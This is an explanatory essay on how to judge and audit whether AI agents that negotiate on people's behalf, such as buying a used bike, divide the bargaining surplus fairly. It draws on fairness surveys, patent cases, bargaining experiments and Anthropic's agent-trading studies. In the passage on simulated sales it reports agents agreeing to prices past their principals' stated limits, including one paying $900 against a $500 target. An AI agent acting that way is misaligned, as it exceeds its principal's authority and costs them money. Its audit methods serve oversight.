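The market price differs from the equal split by half the difference between the two sides' search costs. The error is at most a few dollars, but it can be a large share of the surplus, which is also only a few dollars.

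At the market price, each side gains what it saves by not searching for another deal. Suppose finding another bike would take the buyer's agent 50 cents' worth of effort, while relisting the bike and meeting strangers would take $15 worth of the seller's time. The surplus is $15.50, and she gets $15 of it at the market price of $60. An equal split would have set the price at $52.75. The market price therefore favours the side that has more trouble finding another deal, whereas the walk-away baseline favours the side with the stronger fallback. People who worry about agents that can search thousands of listings may see this as an advantage of using the market price.

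In the original example, the reservation values are still $100 and $40, so neither side can have easy access to a $60 market. Perhaps the buyer needs a bike today and the seller would rather sell to the dealer than wait for another buyer. The price of other bikes is the most accurate stand-in when the surplus is smallest, but here the surplus is $60, and that price is a poor guide to its midpoint. Using it would give the seller 8% of the surplus if comparable bikes had sold for $45, and 83% if they had sold for $90.

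### Prices that people have come to expect

Many people judge a price by comparing it with an earlier one. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, surveyed residents of Toronto and Vancouver by telephone about short stories in which a firm changes a price, rent or wage. In the best-known story, a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Of the 107 people asked about it, 82% called this unfair or very unfair; the other options were acceptable and completely fair.

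Kahneman and colleagues explain these judgements with a reference transaction, a relevant precedent with a known price and a positive profit for the firm. Most people think customers are entitled to the reference price and the firm to its reference profit. The firm may pass on a cost that threatens its profit, but may not raise its profit just because customers have become more dependent on it.

| What the firm does | Called it unfair |
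|---|---|
| A photocopying shop cuts an employee's pay from $9 to $7 an hour because similar workers now accept $7 | 83% |
| The employee leaves, and the shop pays the replacement $7 | 27% |
| In a shortage, a dealer who sold cars at list price charges $200 more | 71% |
| In a shortage, a dealer who sold cars at $200 below list price charges list price | 42% |
| A grocer passes on a 30-cent rise in the wholesale price of lettuce | 21% |
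| A landlord raises the rent to cover higher costs, which will force out a tenant on a fixed income | 25% |
| A landlord adds $40 a month to a planned rent because the tenant's new job is close by | 91% |
| A manager asks four qualified applicants for their lowest acceptable salary and hires the cheapest | 64% |

The landlord who adds $40 to the rent has learned that the tenant is unlikely to leave and, in effect, that the tenant's reservation value has risen. Nine in ten respondents condemned him for using that knowledge. But an equal split would entitle him to half of what the short commute is worth to the tenant. The manager asks for reservation values directly, and most respondents objected to that too, at least when the employer used the answers to pay less.

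The snow shovel example shows the same conflict. A blizzard increases the surplus from selling a shovel at the usual price, and Kahneman and colleagues report that respondents thought it unfair for the store to take any of the increase. If a transit strike raised the bike buyer's limit from $100 to $140, an equal split would raise the price from $70 to $90, while a standard based on past prices would keep it at $70.

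These findings describe opinion, and Kahneman and colleagues claim no moral authority for them. A reference transaction matters to people "because it is normal, not necessarily because it is just". Terms that seem unfair at first can become the reference once people get used to them. Respondents also paid more attention to the number of dollars than to what those dollars could buy. When a company in a community with no inflation cut wages by 7%, 62% called it unfair, but only 22% objected to a 5% raise when inflation was 12%, although the workers lost about as much in real terms. A standard that uses an old price should therefore adjust it for inflation, even if the people affected would not notice.

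The two car dealers raised their prices by the same $200, but one drew far more criticism because list price was the obvious reference for his customers. Whoever chooses the reference can change the verdict. Strangers trading a bike have no shared history to refer to, and Kahneman and colleagues take the prevailing competitive price as the natural reference in such cases, which again gives $60. People may also be more tolerant here than the table suggests, because the surveys were about firms, and the researchers note that people readily accept the highest price the market will bear for goods with an active resale market, such as houses and paintings.

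### How American patent courts treat rules of thumb

In patent cases, American courts have long had to reconstruct bargains that never took place. A patent owner who wins an infringement case is entitled to at least a reasonable royalty. Courts often set it by using a hypothetical negotiation between the owner and the infringer just before the infringement began. Both sides are willing to make a deal and assume that the patent is valid and that the product infringes it. The evidence can include royalties from comparable licences, the profit the invention brings and what the infringer could have used instead.

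Many experts used to start from the 25% rule, which gives the patent owner a quarter of the expected profit from the product. In *Uniloc v. Microsoft* (2011), the patent covered a way to stop people from using unauthorised copies of software. Uniloc's expert found an internal Microsoft document that valued a product key at $10 or more. He took a quarter of the $10 figure, $2.50, and multiplied it by about 226 million licences to get $565 million.

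The Federal Circuit, the court that hears US patent appeals, called the rule a "fundamentally flawed tool" for this purpose, because nothing tied the 25% to this patent or these two companies. A similar rule for the bike would give the seller $25, a quarter of the bike's $100 value to the buyer. She would turn that down and go to the dealer.

In *VirnetX v. Cisco* (2014), the same court rejected an equal split as a starting point. VirnetX's expert estimated the extra profit Apple had made from its FaceTime video calls. Citing Nash's bargaining solution, he assumed that the two companies would have started from an equal division, then reduced VirnetX's share to 45% because its bargaining position was weaker. The court said that Nash's theorem leads to an equal split only if its premises hold, and that the expert had not shown that they fitted these companies. Adjusting the shares afterwards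 did not fix the unsupported starting point. The court threw out a $368 million damages award, partly for this reason.

These decisions don't show that an equal split is unfair. The court wanted a forecast of what two particular companies would have agreed to, whereas a standard that prescribes an equal split needs no evidence that the parties would have reached it themselves. But someone who uses last month's $65 as a stand-in for the fair price of this bike is making a factual claim that the two sales are similar, and should have to support it, as the expert did.

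### Halfway between the last two offers

If there are no comparable sales, the parties still have their own offers. Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, analysed offer-by-offer records from seven very different settings. For each offer, they calculated how far the proposer had moved from their previous offer towards the other side's latest one. In all seven, proposers moved exactly halfway unusually often.

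| Setting | Negotiations | Offers exactly halfway | Increase in the chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars, between US businesses | 21,734 | 18% | 12.0 points |
| Injury claims against a US insurer's customers | 74,356 | 4% | 21.9 points |
| Spanish television game show | 204 | 14% | 15.1 points |
| Auto-rickshaw rides in Jaipur | 2,058 | 19% | 5.7 points |
| Homes in Colorado | 176 | 8% | 15.8 points |
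| Trade tariffs, 1950–51 | 44,048 | 17% | 6.8 points |
| eBay | 6,976,776 | 12% | 8.5 points |

The last column compares halfway offers with what the general trend predicts for equally generous offers. The increases for rickshaws and homes were not statistically significant. For homes, the two "offers" are the list price and the buyer's first bid. For tariffs, they are usually zero and the existing tariff.

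Halfway offers were accepted more often than offers that gave the other side slightly more, which is hard to explain if people only care about the price. The published version, *Splitting the Difference in Incomplete‐Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), adds that halfway offers are less likely to make the other side leave.

A halfway offer lies between two bargaining positions, not two reservation values, so it does not divide the surplus equally. Keniston and colleagues suggest that it can still seem fair because of what each side can infer from a refusal. Suppose the bike seller asks for $90 and the agent refuses. A rational buyer with a limit below $90 would always refuse, while one with a higher limit might have accepted, depending on what he expected the seller to do next. The buyer can therefore claim that his refusal disproves any limit above $90, which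 makes $90 the highest limit the seller can attribute to him without facing that objection.

If the seller then refuses $50, the agent uses the same reasoning and treats her minimum as at least $50. The potential surplus is now the range from $50 to $90, and $70 splits it in half. This assumes that people draw conclusions only from refusals and ignore what the size of a counteroffer might reveal. Keniston and colleagues consider this realistic because it takes much less calculation. The buyer's actual limit is $100, so he was bluffing when he refused $90, but he can't easily admit that now.

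The $70 matches the true equal split only because both offers are $50 away from the reservation value of the side that made them. If the agent had opened at $20, the halfway price would have been $55, and the seller would have received a quarter of the surplus. In general, if the buyer's offer is x dollars below his limit and the seller's is y dollars above her minimum, the halfway price is

(b + s) / 2 + (y − x) / 2.

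Each extra dollar of exaggeration moves the price by fifty cents, as it did when the agent asked the seller for her minimum. Language models are especially vulnerable to exaggerated offers because their final prices closely follow the opening offer.

The order of the offers also matters when the two sides split the difference repeatedly. If the seller asks for $90, the agent answers with $50, and they then take turns moving halfway to the other's last offer, the next offers are $70, $60, $65 and $62.50. They settle at $63.33, which is a third of the first offer plus two-thirds of the second. If the agent had opened with $50 and the seller had answered with $90, they would have settled at $76.67, so an agent that knew this would wait for the seller to go first.

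People resist extreme openings somewhat. In the six settings where Keniston and colleagues could check, the third offer was less likely to fall halfway between the first two if the buyer's offer was a very small fraction of the seller's. For the game show, the rickshaws and the homes, halfway offers were most common when the lower of the first two offers was 60% to 90% of the higher. An offer of $20 is only 22% of a $90 asking price, so many sellers would refuse to meet it halfway. An offer of $40 is less obviously extreme, and it would still bring the halfway price down to $65.

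The high end has the same weakness. On eBay, many buyers respond to a list price by offering exactly half of it, as if splitting the difference between that price and zero. A seller who expects this can list her bike at $140 to attract a first offer of $70. Insurers, by contrast, seldom offered half of an injured person's first demand, since those demands were often far above any likely settlement.

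Keniston and colleagues also had some figures that only one side knew during the talks, such as used-car sellers' secret reserve prices. People mostly split the difference between public offers, rather than between an offer and their own private figure. An agent that meets the seller halfway is therefore following a polite convention, which does not show that it tried to divide the surplus.

### How people settle when they don't know the surplus

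Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2023), in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, tested whether people divide gains less equally when they can't see those gains. They assigned 374 people to the role of buyer or seller for thirty rounds with changing partners. The item was worth 70 or 90 points to the buyer and cost the seller 10 or 30 points, with each value equally likely. The buyer made one offer, and the seller accepted or refused it. Everyone knew their own value or cost, and the researchers varied who also knew the other side's.

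| Who knew both figures | Inequality | Seller's share of the available gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 10.2 points | 39.0% |
| Seller only | 20.1 points | 35.1% |
| Buyer only | 20.6 points | 34.5% |
| Neither side | 25.0 points | 31.9% |

The table covers the last ten rounds. Inequality is the buyer's percentage share minus the seller's, counted as zero for refused offers and for deals that gave the seller at least half. Inequality more than doubled when neither side knew the other's figure, although 86% to 89% of offers were accepted in every version.

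Much of the change came from buyers with a value of 90, who made offers similar to those of buyers with a value of 70 when sellers couldn't see the buyer's value. Sellers overestimated how often low offers came from buyers who could not afford much more. When sellers didn't know the buyer's value, those with high costs were also about 14 percentage points more likely to accept a given offer if the buyer didn't know their costs than if the buyer did.

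Keniston and colleagues point out that in an earlier version of these data, when only the seller knew both figures, the most common offer was halfway between the buyer's value and the lowest cost the seller might have. A buyer with a value of 90 would offer 50. This splits the surplus equally with a seller whose cost is 10, but gives a seller whose cost is 30 only a third of it. The buyer is making the same mistake as assuming that the bike seller would take $20, and the mistake works in the buyer's favor.

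The experiment is relevant to every stand-in in this section because a seller who doesn't know the buyer's limit can't tell whether a price is fair or only looks fair. If the agent offers her $55, she can tell herself that the buyer's limit is probably $70, which would make $55 an equal split. Her willingness to accept the offer is therefore weak evidence that the price was fair.

More information can also make agreement harder. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023) had people bargain over three items at once, in any order and with as many offers as they liked. Telling them the total surplus helped them agree when the surplus was small, as long as they could make offers on several items together. When the surplus was large, knowing the total led some to hold out because they disagreed about whether a fifty-fifty division was right. Without that information,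 people's views on fairness did not affect the outcome.

Meeting the other side halfway was the most common pattern in these negotiations whatever people knew, even though the rules didn't require them to take turns. A stand-in can thus help two people agree because they don't have to discuss the size of the surplus. Whether that is worth the more unequal shares depends on how much they would lose if the deal failed.

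### Signs that a stand-in has failed

A market price means little if hardly anyone trades the item. Kuyumcuoğlu describes a collector who lacks a single piece of rare porcelain, and a shop owner who raises the price after hearing of his interest. The collector may feel overcharged, but there is no standard price to compare with, because a piece that rare is not widely traded. For more ordinary goods, an average price is unreliable when it comes from a few sales at widely different prices. If three similar bikes sold for $35, $60 and $85, the average is $60, with a standard error of about $14. An error of that size does as much harm as misjudging the seller's reservation value by $29, because the equal split shifts by only half of any error in her value.

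List prices are unreliable for a different reason: the seller chooses them. In Keniston and colleagues' eBay records, list prices averaged $151 and agreed prices $91. The two averages cover different items, since only 29% of the negotiations led to a sale, but the gap is too large for list prices to be a safe guide to what people pay. A standard should be based on completed sales where possible. If only listings are available, frequent discounts and listings that stay up for months are signs that the prices are too high. The FTC's guides on deceptive pricing cover a related trick, in which a shop sets an inflated price so that it can later advertise a large reduction.

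Completed sales can mislead too if one side had the upper hand in them. Suppose bikes start out selling for $70, and every month buyers' agents pay 5% less than the previous month's average. After ten months the price is about $42, and sellers have lost almost all of the surplus even though each purchase was within 5% of the benchmark. One sign of this is that prices fall steadily while the supply and condition of the bikes stay the same. Another is that most of the sales in the data involve the same large buyer or the same provider's agents.

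In the patent case *LaserDynamics v. Quanta* (2012), the Federal Circuit ruled out a $6 million settlement as evidence of what a licence was worth. The company that paid it had settled on the eve of trial, after the judge had punished it for its conduct in the case, and the amount was six times the next highest licence fee for the same patent. A standard for agents could similarly exclude sales made under unusual pressure, but a classifieds site's records rarely show which sales those were.

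Like any posted price, even an accurate market price can prevent good deals, such as one with a seller who needs $65 because she still enjoys riding her bike. In a harsher example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone needs cash after a burglary and would sell her phone for $100. With more time she might get as much as $1,000, but the only buyer around will pay no more than $200. An equal split would set the price at $150, which takes advantage of the burglary, but at $1,000 the buyer would refuse and she would get no cash. If many sellers refuse a reference price that buyers readily accept, it is probably too low for the sellers.

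Allowing exceptions brings back the problem the stand-in was meant to solve. If refusing $60 gets a seller $70, one who needs only $40 will refuse as well. The seller who enjoys her bike can't prove her value with a dealer's offer, but the standard could require sellers to wait for the higher price. A seller who needs $40 gains $20 by accepting now and $30 by holding out, so the wait would have to reduce her gain by at least a third to deter her. The seller who really needs $65 would then gain about $3 instead of $5, and the buyer would also lose a third of his gain.

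## Checking whether a division was fair

Suppose the bike sold for $60 to a buyer with a limit of $100. Someone checking the sale record can't tell whether the agent split the surplus equally, because the record doesn't include the seller's reservation value. The split was equal if that value was $20, but she received only a third of the surplus if it was $40.

Checking whether a price split the gains equally requires knowing both the buyer's limit and the seller's minimum. The buyer knows only his own limit. The seller knows her minimum is $40 and can work out that $60 would be an equal split if the buyer's limit were $80, but she can't tell whether it was. An outsider who sees only the price knows neither figure.

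Sometimes the price alone is enough to show that a split was unequal. If the same buyer had paid $45, the seller would have received 45% of the surplus if she had been willing to give the bike away, and less if her minimum was higher. Any price below half the buyer's limit therefore gives the seller less than half the surplus, unless she would have paid to get rid of the bike. At $60, her share could be anything from zero to 60%, depending on her minimum.

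### What a long record of sales can rule out

Checking more sales doesn't by itself show whether the divisions were fair. Suppose the agent buys bikes for three buyers, each with a limit of $100, at prices of $55, $60 and $72. All three prices are equal splits if the sellers' minimums were $10, $20 and $44. Any price p is an equal split if the seller's minimum was 2p − 100, so a checker who knows nothing about the sellers can't rule out an equal split.

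*Learning from a Piece of Pie* (Chiappori, Donni and Komunjer, 2012) studies a general version of this problem. An observer knows how much money two parties divided, what each received and the circumstances of the bargain, but not how the parties value money or what they would have had without a deal. In the bike sale, the sum to divide would be the $100 that the bike is worth to the buyer, and the seller's share would be the price. Chiappori and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, the Nash rule could have produced any outcome.

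An observer can test the equal-split rule if they can assume that some circumstances affect only one side. The buyer's limit is a good candidate, because the seller doesn't know it and it doesn't change the lowest price she would accept. Suppose a firm's agents buy bikes from similar sellers for some principals with limits of $100 and others with limits of $120. Under an equal split, the agents would pay $10 more on average when the limit is $120. If they pay only $2 more, they are not splitting the surplus equally, whatever the sellers' minimums are. The Nash rule with unknown attitudes to risk is harder to refute, since it requires only that buyer and seller each get some of the extra $20.

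An agent can pass this test and still be unfair. For example, an agent that assumes every seller would take $20 pays $60 for the first group and $70 for the second, which is the right difference. A test that changes what sellers would accept would reveal the error. If dealers start paying $10 more for this model, sellers with a dealer's offer need $10 more and the price should rise by $5, but this agent's price would stay the same. An agent that always pays $10 less than the true midpoint would pass both tests, because they measure only how the price responds to a change.

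*On the Consistency of Data with Bargaining Theories* (Chambers and Echenique, 2014) assumes that the observer also knows what each party would have had without a deal, but not the parties' preferences or how they bargained. If both parties always have the same fallback, the Nash rule, the egalitarian rule and a utilitarian rule that maximises the sum of payoffs have the same observable consequence: one party's amount never falls when the other's rises.

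Suppose two partners with no fallback divide $60 as $20 and $40, and later divide $90 as $30 and $60. These divisions fit all three rules, even though the first partner gets only a third each time, because the partners may value money differently. If they then divide $100 as $25 and $75, the data refute all three rules, because the first partner gets $5 less than in the $90 division and the second gets $15 more. When fallbacks vary from one bargain to the next, each rule has its own test. Carvajal and González's *On Refutability of the Nash Bargaining Solution* (2014) is related work.

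A standard can avoid much of this difficulty by counting gains in dollars. Anyone who knows that the seller needed $40 and the buyer's limit was $100 can check a $60 sale by subtraction, without a theory of how either values money. The checker still needs both reservation values and must not infer them by assuming that the split was fair. An analyst who assumes that the parties followed the Nash rule would infer from the $60 price and $100 limit that the seller's minimum was $20, and this method would make the split look equal in every sale. Chiappori and colleagues argue that empirical work should use more general versions of Nash bargaining than it usually does.

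### Values from auction records

Larsen's *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (2021) estimates reservation values without assuming any particular division. The data cover more than 250,000 attempts to sell used cars at wholesale auctions in the United States. Before each auction, the seller sets a secret reserve price. If the highest bid is below it, the seller and the highest bidder can bargain through alternating offers.

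The auction prices help estimate how much buyers value the cars. In an auction with rising prices, a bidder should drop out when the price reaches what the car is worth to them, so the final price is roughly the second-highest bidder's value. If two bidders' values are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, the final price averages $33. If the average is $40, the range probably extends to $120. This estimate requires assumptions about how bidders' values are related and an adjustment for differences between cars.

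Sellers' decisions give a range for the share of sellers who need no more than a given price. A seller who accepts $50 needs at most $50, and one who walks away from it for good needs at least that much. If 30 of 100 sellers accept $50, 25 walk away and 45 make a counteroffer, then between 30% and 75% of them need $50 or less, because the 45 who made counteroffers could belong to either group.

Larsen used such estimates to measure efficiency, and found that bargaining achieved 80% to 91% of the gains possible under the best procedure. The same estimates could also help check how groups of sellers fare. Suppose the records showed that bike sellers need between $30 and $50 on average, and an agent paid them $65 on behalf of buyers with $100 limits. The sellers as a group would have received between 30% and 50% of the surplus. This doesn't reveal any particular seller's share, and a classifieds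 site has no auctions from which to estimate buyers' values.

### The same people in four markets

The participants in Project Deal traded in four separate markets at once, which allows a comparison that ordinary sales records don't. Anthropic interviewed the 69 employees who volunteered and gave each an agent with instructions based on the interview. In two markets, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, represented everyone. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants completed a survey before learning which market was real and that the models differed. In the real market, which used only Opus, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

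| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| 44 items sold by Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other | Opus got $3.64 more |
| Opus instead of Haiku as seller of the same item, all four markets | $2.68 more |
| Opus instead of Haiku as buyer of the same item, all four markets | $2.45 less |
| Deals per person in the mixed markets | 2.07 more with Opus |
| A lab-grown ruby | $65 with Opus as seller, $35 with Haiku |
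| A broken folding bike | $65 with Opus as seller, $38 with Haiku |

Comparing prices for the same items matters. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the same-item estimate of the buyer model's effect, probably in part because the two pairings traded different things. Even the same-item estimates may be too high, since the agents chose their own deals and Opus may have found better opportunities.

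The bike had the same owner and buyer in both markets, and the agents' instructions came from the same interviews, so the reservation values should have been the same. If both prices were acceptable to both people, the surplus was at least $27. If the buyer's limit was no more than the $100 budget and the seller's minimum was at least $0, the surplus was at most $100. The $27 price difference therefore shifted at least 27% of the surplus from one person to the other.

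Neither price is clearly the fair one. A price of $65 splits the surplus equally if the seller needed $30 and the buyer would have paid $100, and $38 does if the seller would have given the bike away and the buyer's limit was $76. Both pairs of limits are conceivable for a ten-year-old bike that needed repairs.

### Why stated prices do not reveal the shares

The participants told Claude what they hoped to get for their items and the least they would accept, but their stated minimums may differ from their true reservation values. They had less reason to exaggerate to their own agent than to a buyer. Still, a seller who would take $40 may tell her agent $60 to make it bargain harder.

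Anthropic's comparison of negotiating styles shows how much adjusting for asking prices can change a result. Claude read the interviews and identified the participants who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Their items sold for about $6 more than other people's, but their asking prices had also been about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the remaining difference was about $1 and not statistically significant.

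If those figures applied to our seller, starting from a fair price of $70, the new price would be $76. If she really needs $26 more than before, her minimum is now $66, and she gets only 29% of the surplus. If her minimum is still $40 and she has only started asking for more, she gets 60%. In both cases, the record would contain a higher asking price and a higher sale price.

To account for asking prices, Anthropic measured what share of the gap between the seller's minimum and asking price the agent captured. This resembles a share of the surplus, but both prices come from the seller. If a bike has an asking price of $75 and a minimum of $30, a sale at $65 captures 78% of the gap. If the buyer's limit is $100, the same sale gives the seller half of the surplus.

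The fairness ratings cannot replace the missing values. They averaged close to the neutral 4 for both models, on a scale where 1 means unfair to one party and 7 means unfair to the other. That average could mean that nearly everyone thought the deals were fair, or that as many people chose 2 as chose 6. Participants also could not see the other side's limit. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance.

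### Collecting values for the check alone

For Project Swap, Anthropic collected preferences separately from the conversation that instructed the agent. Employees in six offices ranked ten books themselves, so the researchers could check the agents against those rankings. The agents matched the employees' rankings on 61% of pairs.

Such rankings help a checker distinguish an agent that bargained badly from one that misunderstood its principal. If someone ends up with a book she ranked ninth because her agent thought she would love it, the other side has not necessarily treated her unfairly. Anthropic also reran each trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did, so checking only an agent's instructions could miss much of what determines the division.

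Rankings can't show that two people gained equally, because someone who moves from her sixth choice to her third may gain far more than someone who moves from fifth to first. Checking a division against a standard based on surplus shares therefore requires amounts of money.

A sales platform could similarly collect those amounts by asking buyers and sellers for their limits before the talks and hiding them from the agents. To give people a reason to answer honestly, it could pick one sale in twenty at random and replace the negotiation with a randomly drawn price. The sale would go through if the price met both limits. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak proposed this use of random prices in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964). In the other nineteen sales, the agents would negotiate as usual, and the platform would later compare the price with the limits.

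The seller gains nothing by overstating her minimum, because her answer matters only when the price is random. But she also loses very little. If she reports $60 instead of $40 and the random price lies between $0 and $100, she misses a worthwhile sale 20% of the time and loses an average of $10 each time. Her expected loss is $2 when the price is random, or 10 cents overall, since that happens only one time in twenty. The students in Parco and Murphy's experiment often shaded their offers even when doing so could only cost them money, so the platform would have to explain the procedure well and assure sellers that their answers could not influence any later deal.

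### Examining the agent

If a checker can't find out the values behind a sale, it can examine the agent that made the sale. Unlike a person selling a house, an agent makes many deals, and an operator can rerun it under controlled conditions. The last check in the table is attestation, which is verifiable evidence that an agent used the declared data or followed the declared rule.

| Check | What it can show | A fault it would miss |
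|---|---|---|
| Simulated sales with assigned values | The exact surplus share in every test sale | The operator uses a harsher agent in real sales |
| Running a sale again with another agent | How much the price depends on the agent | Both agents underpay |
| Comparing groups of sellers | Whether one group gets less for similar bikes | The agent underpays both groups equally |
| Reading the rule in advance | How it would divide a given surplus | It relies on a wrong belief about sellers |
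| Attestation | Which data and rule produced the price | The buyer declared a false limit |

#### Simulated sales

Bergemann and colleagues could calculate exact surplus shares because they wrote both reservation values into the agents' instructions. Each of the five models played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations.

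Agents made binding offers through a separate command, so the researchers never had to decide whether a price mentioned in a message was a real offer. In 200 of the 600 listings, the buyer's limit was below the seller's minimum, so any deal broke at least one side's instructions. Sellers agreed to prices below their own minimum in up to 2.3% of these negotiations, though one model, o3, never did. In a different study described by Stanford HAI, an agent for someone who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone agreed to pay $900. A checker can find errors like these using only the agent's own instructions and the price.

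The Yale instructions told agents to bargain hard and suggested opening with aggressive offers. A test of a fairness standard could keep the listings and assigned values but replace those instructions. The mix of test cases also matters, because the stronger models captured similar shares at every price level, while the weaker ones did well only on expensive items, where a wide gap between the two limits left room for mistakes. An agent tested only on expensive goods could pass and still treat the sellers of cheap ones badly. Because sellers posted the first price in every negotiation, a tester should try the agent as both buyer and seller.

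This kind of test quickly exposes an agent that always assumes the seller's minimum is $20. The agent pays every seller $60, which gives half the surplus to a seller who needs $20, a third to one who needs $40 and 11% to one who needs $55. But the agent would get a perfect score if every test seller needed $20. The assigned values therefore have to resemble those of real sellers, so the scarcity of data on reservation values affects the test as much as it affects the agent.

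Running enough test sales is a smaller obstacle. If sellers' shares typically vary by about 20 percentage points around their average, about 170 sales are enough to estimate the average to within 3 points. The average alone can mislead, because an agent that gives half its sellers 20% and the other half 80% has the same average as one that gives every seller 50%. A tester should also report how many sellers received very little.

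#### Running the sale again

Using the same instructions with a different model isolates the agent's effect on the price, as the two sales of the folding bike did. One pair of runs is weak evidence because the same model may reach a different price the next time, so the tester should repeat each version and compare the averages. This is easy when agents represent both sides, but a human seller who has already sold her bike for $60 would negotiate differently the second time.

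The same percentage difference in price can be a small or large share of the surplus. Stanford HAI reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more in retail negotiations than when the agents were equally capable. On a $70 bike with a surplus of $60, that is $1.40, or about 2% of the surplus. On a $20,000 car with a surplus of $1,000, it is $400, or 40% of the surplus.

#### Comparing groups

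If two groups sell similar bikes, the prices they get can be compared without knowing their reservation values. But an equal split can produce a price gap, since sellers with a $40 offer from a dealer get $70 and those without one get $50. If the sellers without an offer mostly live in poorer areas, an agent that splits exactly equally will appear to discriminate. An agent that looks up each seller's minimum and pays one dollar more would produce a larger gap, with prices of $41 and $1, although every seller gains the same $1. A flat price of $50 would produce no gap, although it gives different sellers very different shares of the gain.

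In a paired test, the tester sends the agent two listings for the same bike from simulated sellers who differ only in their postcode, or only in whether they say they are moving on Friday. Any consistent difference in price must come from how the agent treats that detail. The test can prove that the agent uses information it is supposed to ignore, but not that either price is fair.

#### Reading the rule

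If ordinary software calculates the price, a checker can read the formula before any sale. For a posted price, the checker can also work out whether it would be KS-fair for a given distribution of values. The checker can reject some rules outright, such as one that lowers the offer whenever a seller seems short of money. When a language model chooses the price, the checker learns less from reading its instructions, because telling the model to split the surplus equally doesn't determine what it will do.

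The rule's assumptions about sellers need a separate check. If the agent believes that sellers' minimums are equally likely to be anywhere from $20 to $70, it should expect 80 of 100 sellers to accept a final offer of $60. With chance variation, the number would usually fall between 72 and 88. If only 60 accept, the agent's estimate of the minimums is too low and it has probably been underpaying. The test works only with offers that sellers believe are final, because otherwise they may refuse $60 hoping for more.

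### Proof of what the agent did

Auditing the rule does little good if the operator can switch to another one later. Xie divides the evidence that could prevent this into four kinds. Evidence about the mandate shows what the principal authorised. Evidence about data shows which types of information the agent included or left out. Evidence about execution shows that the agreed code produced the offer. The fourth kind links later feedback to a particular transaction.

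In the bike example, the evidence might show that the buyer authorised an equal split with a limit of $100, that the agent used the bike's model and past sales but not the seller's remark about moving on Friday, and that the code calculated (100 + 45) / 2 = $72.50. As a benchmark, Xie multiplies the coverage of these three stages, so evidence that covers 90% of each covers about 73% of the whole. If there is no evidence about which data the agent used, the total is zero even if the other two stages are fully covered.

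One simple way to make divisions checkable is for the operator to publish a digital fingerprint of the pricing code, the starting belief and the buyer's instructions before the first sale. The fingerprint is a short string calculated from the files, and it changes if anyone alters them. The agent then records the inputs for every sale. An auditor confirms that the files match the fingerprint, runs the code on the recorded inputs and compares the result with the price the agent paid. Cryptographic proofs can in principle allow the same check without showing the auditor the buyer's limit.

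Evidence about an agent's information has a different effect from evidence about its conduct. In Xie's earlier example, a seller's agent with good news about an item asked for $64, and a buyer's agent that also had good news would pay at most $61. If the seller's agent can prove that its news was good, the buyer's agent raises its estimate of the item's value from $122 to $140. It will then pay up to $70, so the deal goes through.

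If the buyer's agent had received bad news, the same proof would raise the most it would pay from $39 to $54, so it would still refuse $64. Proof that the seller's agent had asked for exactly half of its estimate would not settle the disagreement either, unless it also showed where the estimate came from. Evidence about conduct helps with a separate risk, that the seller's agent broke its own rule to charge more.

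Xie emphasises that no proof of this kind establishes what the item is really worth to anyone. Suppose our buyer declares a limit of $80 instead of $100, and the agent knows that the seller needs $40. The code calculates a price of $60 and every record is in order, but the seller receives only a third of the real surplus. A binding limit gives the buyer some reason to be honest, because the agent would have to turn down a seller who needs $85. But he may well accept that risk to save $10 on most bikes. Data evidence has a similar weakness, since the operator could have built the starting belief from information the agent never accesses.

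Operators also have mixed incentives to provide proof. In Xie's model, sellers provide too little verification when they ignore that it saves buyers inspection costs and benefits future trade. They can provide too much when it helps them justify a higher price. If a platform leaves the choice to operators, it may therefore receive plenty of evidence for high estimates and little evidence of restraint. Platforms should instead require evidence about the rule and the data from both sides.

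### Whether the standard is checkable at all

A sceptic could argue from the $60 sale that a standard for dividing the surplus only rewards good excuses, because an agent that underpays can always say it believed the seller would take $20, and nobody can prove otherwise. The sceptic would instead regulate conduct, for example by banning lies and pressure, and leave the price to the parties.

It is usually hard to check whether a single bargain between two people was fair. The buyer's belief about the seller leaves no record, the negotiation can't be repeated, and the seller has a stake in what she reports as her minimum. Conduct rules wouldn't determine the division either, since an honest agent can still make too low an opening offer.

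The excuse is much weaker for software that buys thousands of bikes. The operator has to record the $20 belief somewhere in the system, and a checker can compare it with sealed limits or with the number of sellers who refuse final offers. If the agent is supposed to calculate a midpoint, a test with assigned values shows whether it does, and attestation can show that the same code set the price in real sales. A checker can do all of this without knowing the complaining seller's true minimum.

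The seller can learn that the agent followed its rule in her case and that the rule treats sellers fairly on average, but not whether she received half of the surplus in her own sale, which is probably what she wants to know. That may be enough for a bike. Someone whose whole salary depends on one negotiation has more reason to demand evidence about their own case, such as the employer's approved salary range, because they have no later deals over which errors in the estimate could even out.

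To tell whether an agent broke the standard, a checker has to compare the price with what the agent could have known when it set it. Knowing both sides' limits is not enough. For example, an agent might correctly believe that sellers' minimums are spread evenly between $20 and $70, and pay each seller $72.50 on behalf of a buyer with a $100 limit. The two sides gain the same on average, but only 46% of the sellers receive between 40% and 60% of the surplus. A checker who counted every split outside that range as a violation would find one in more than half of the agent's sales, even though the agent could not tell the sellers apart.
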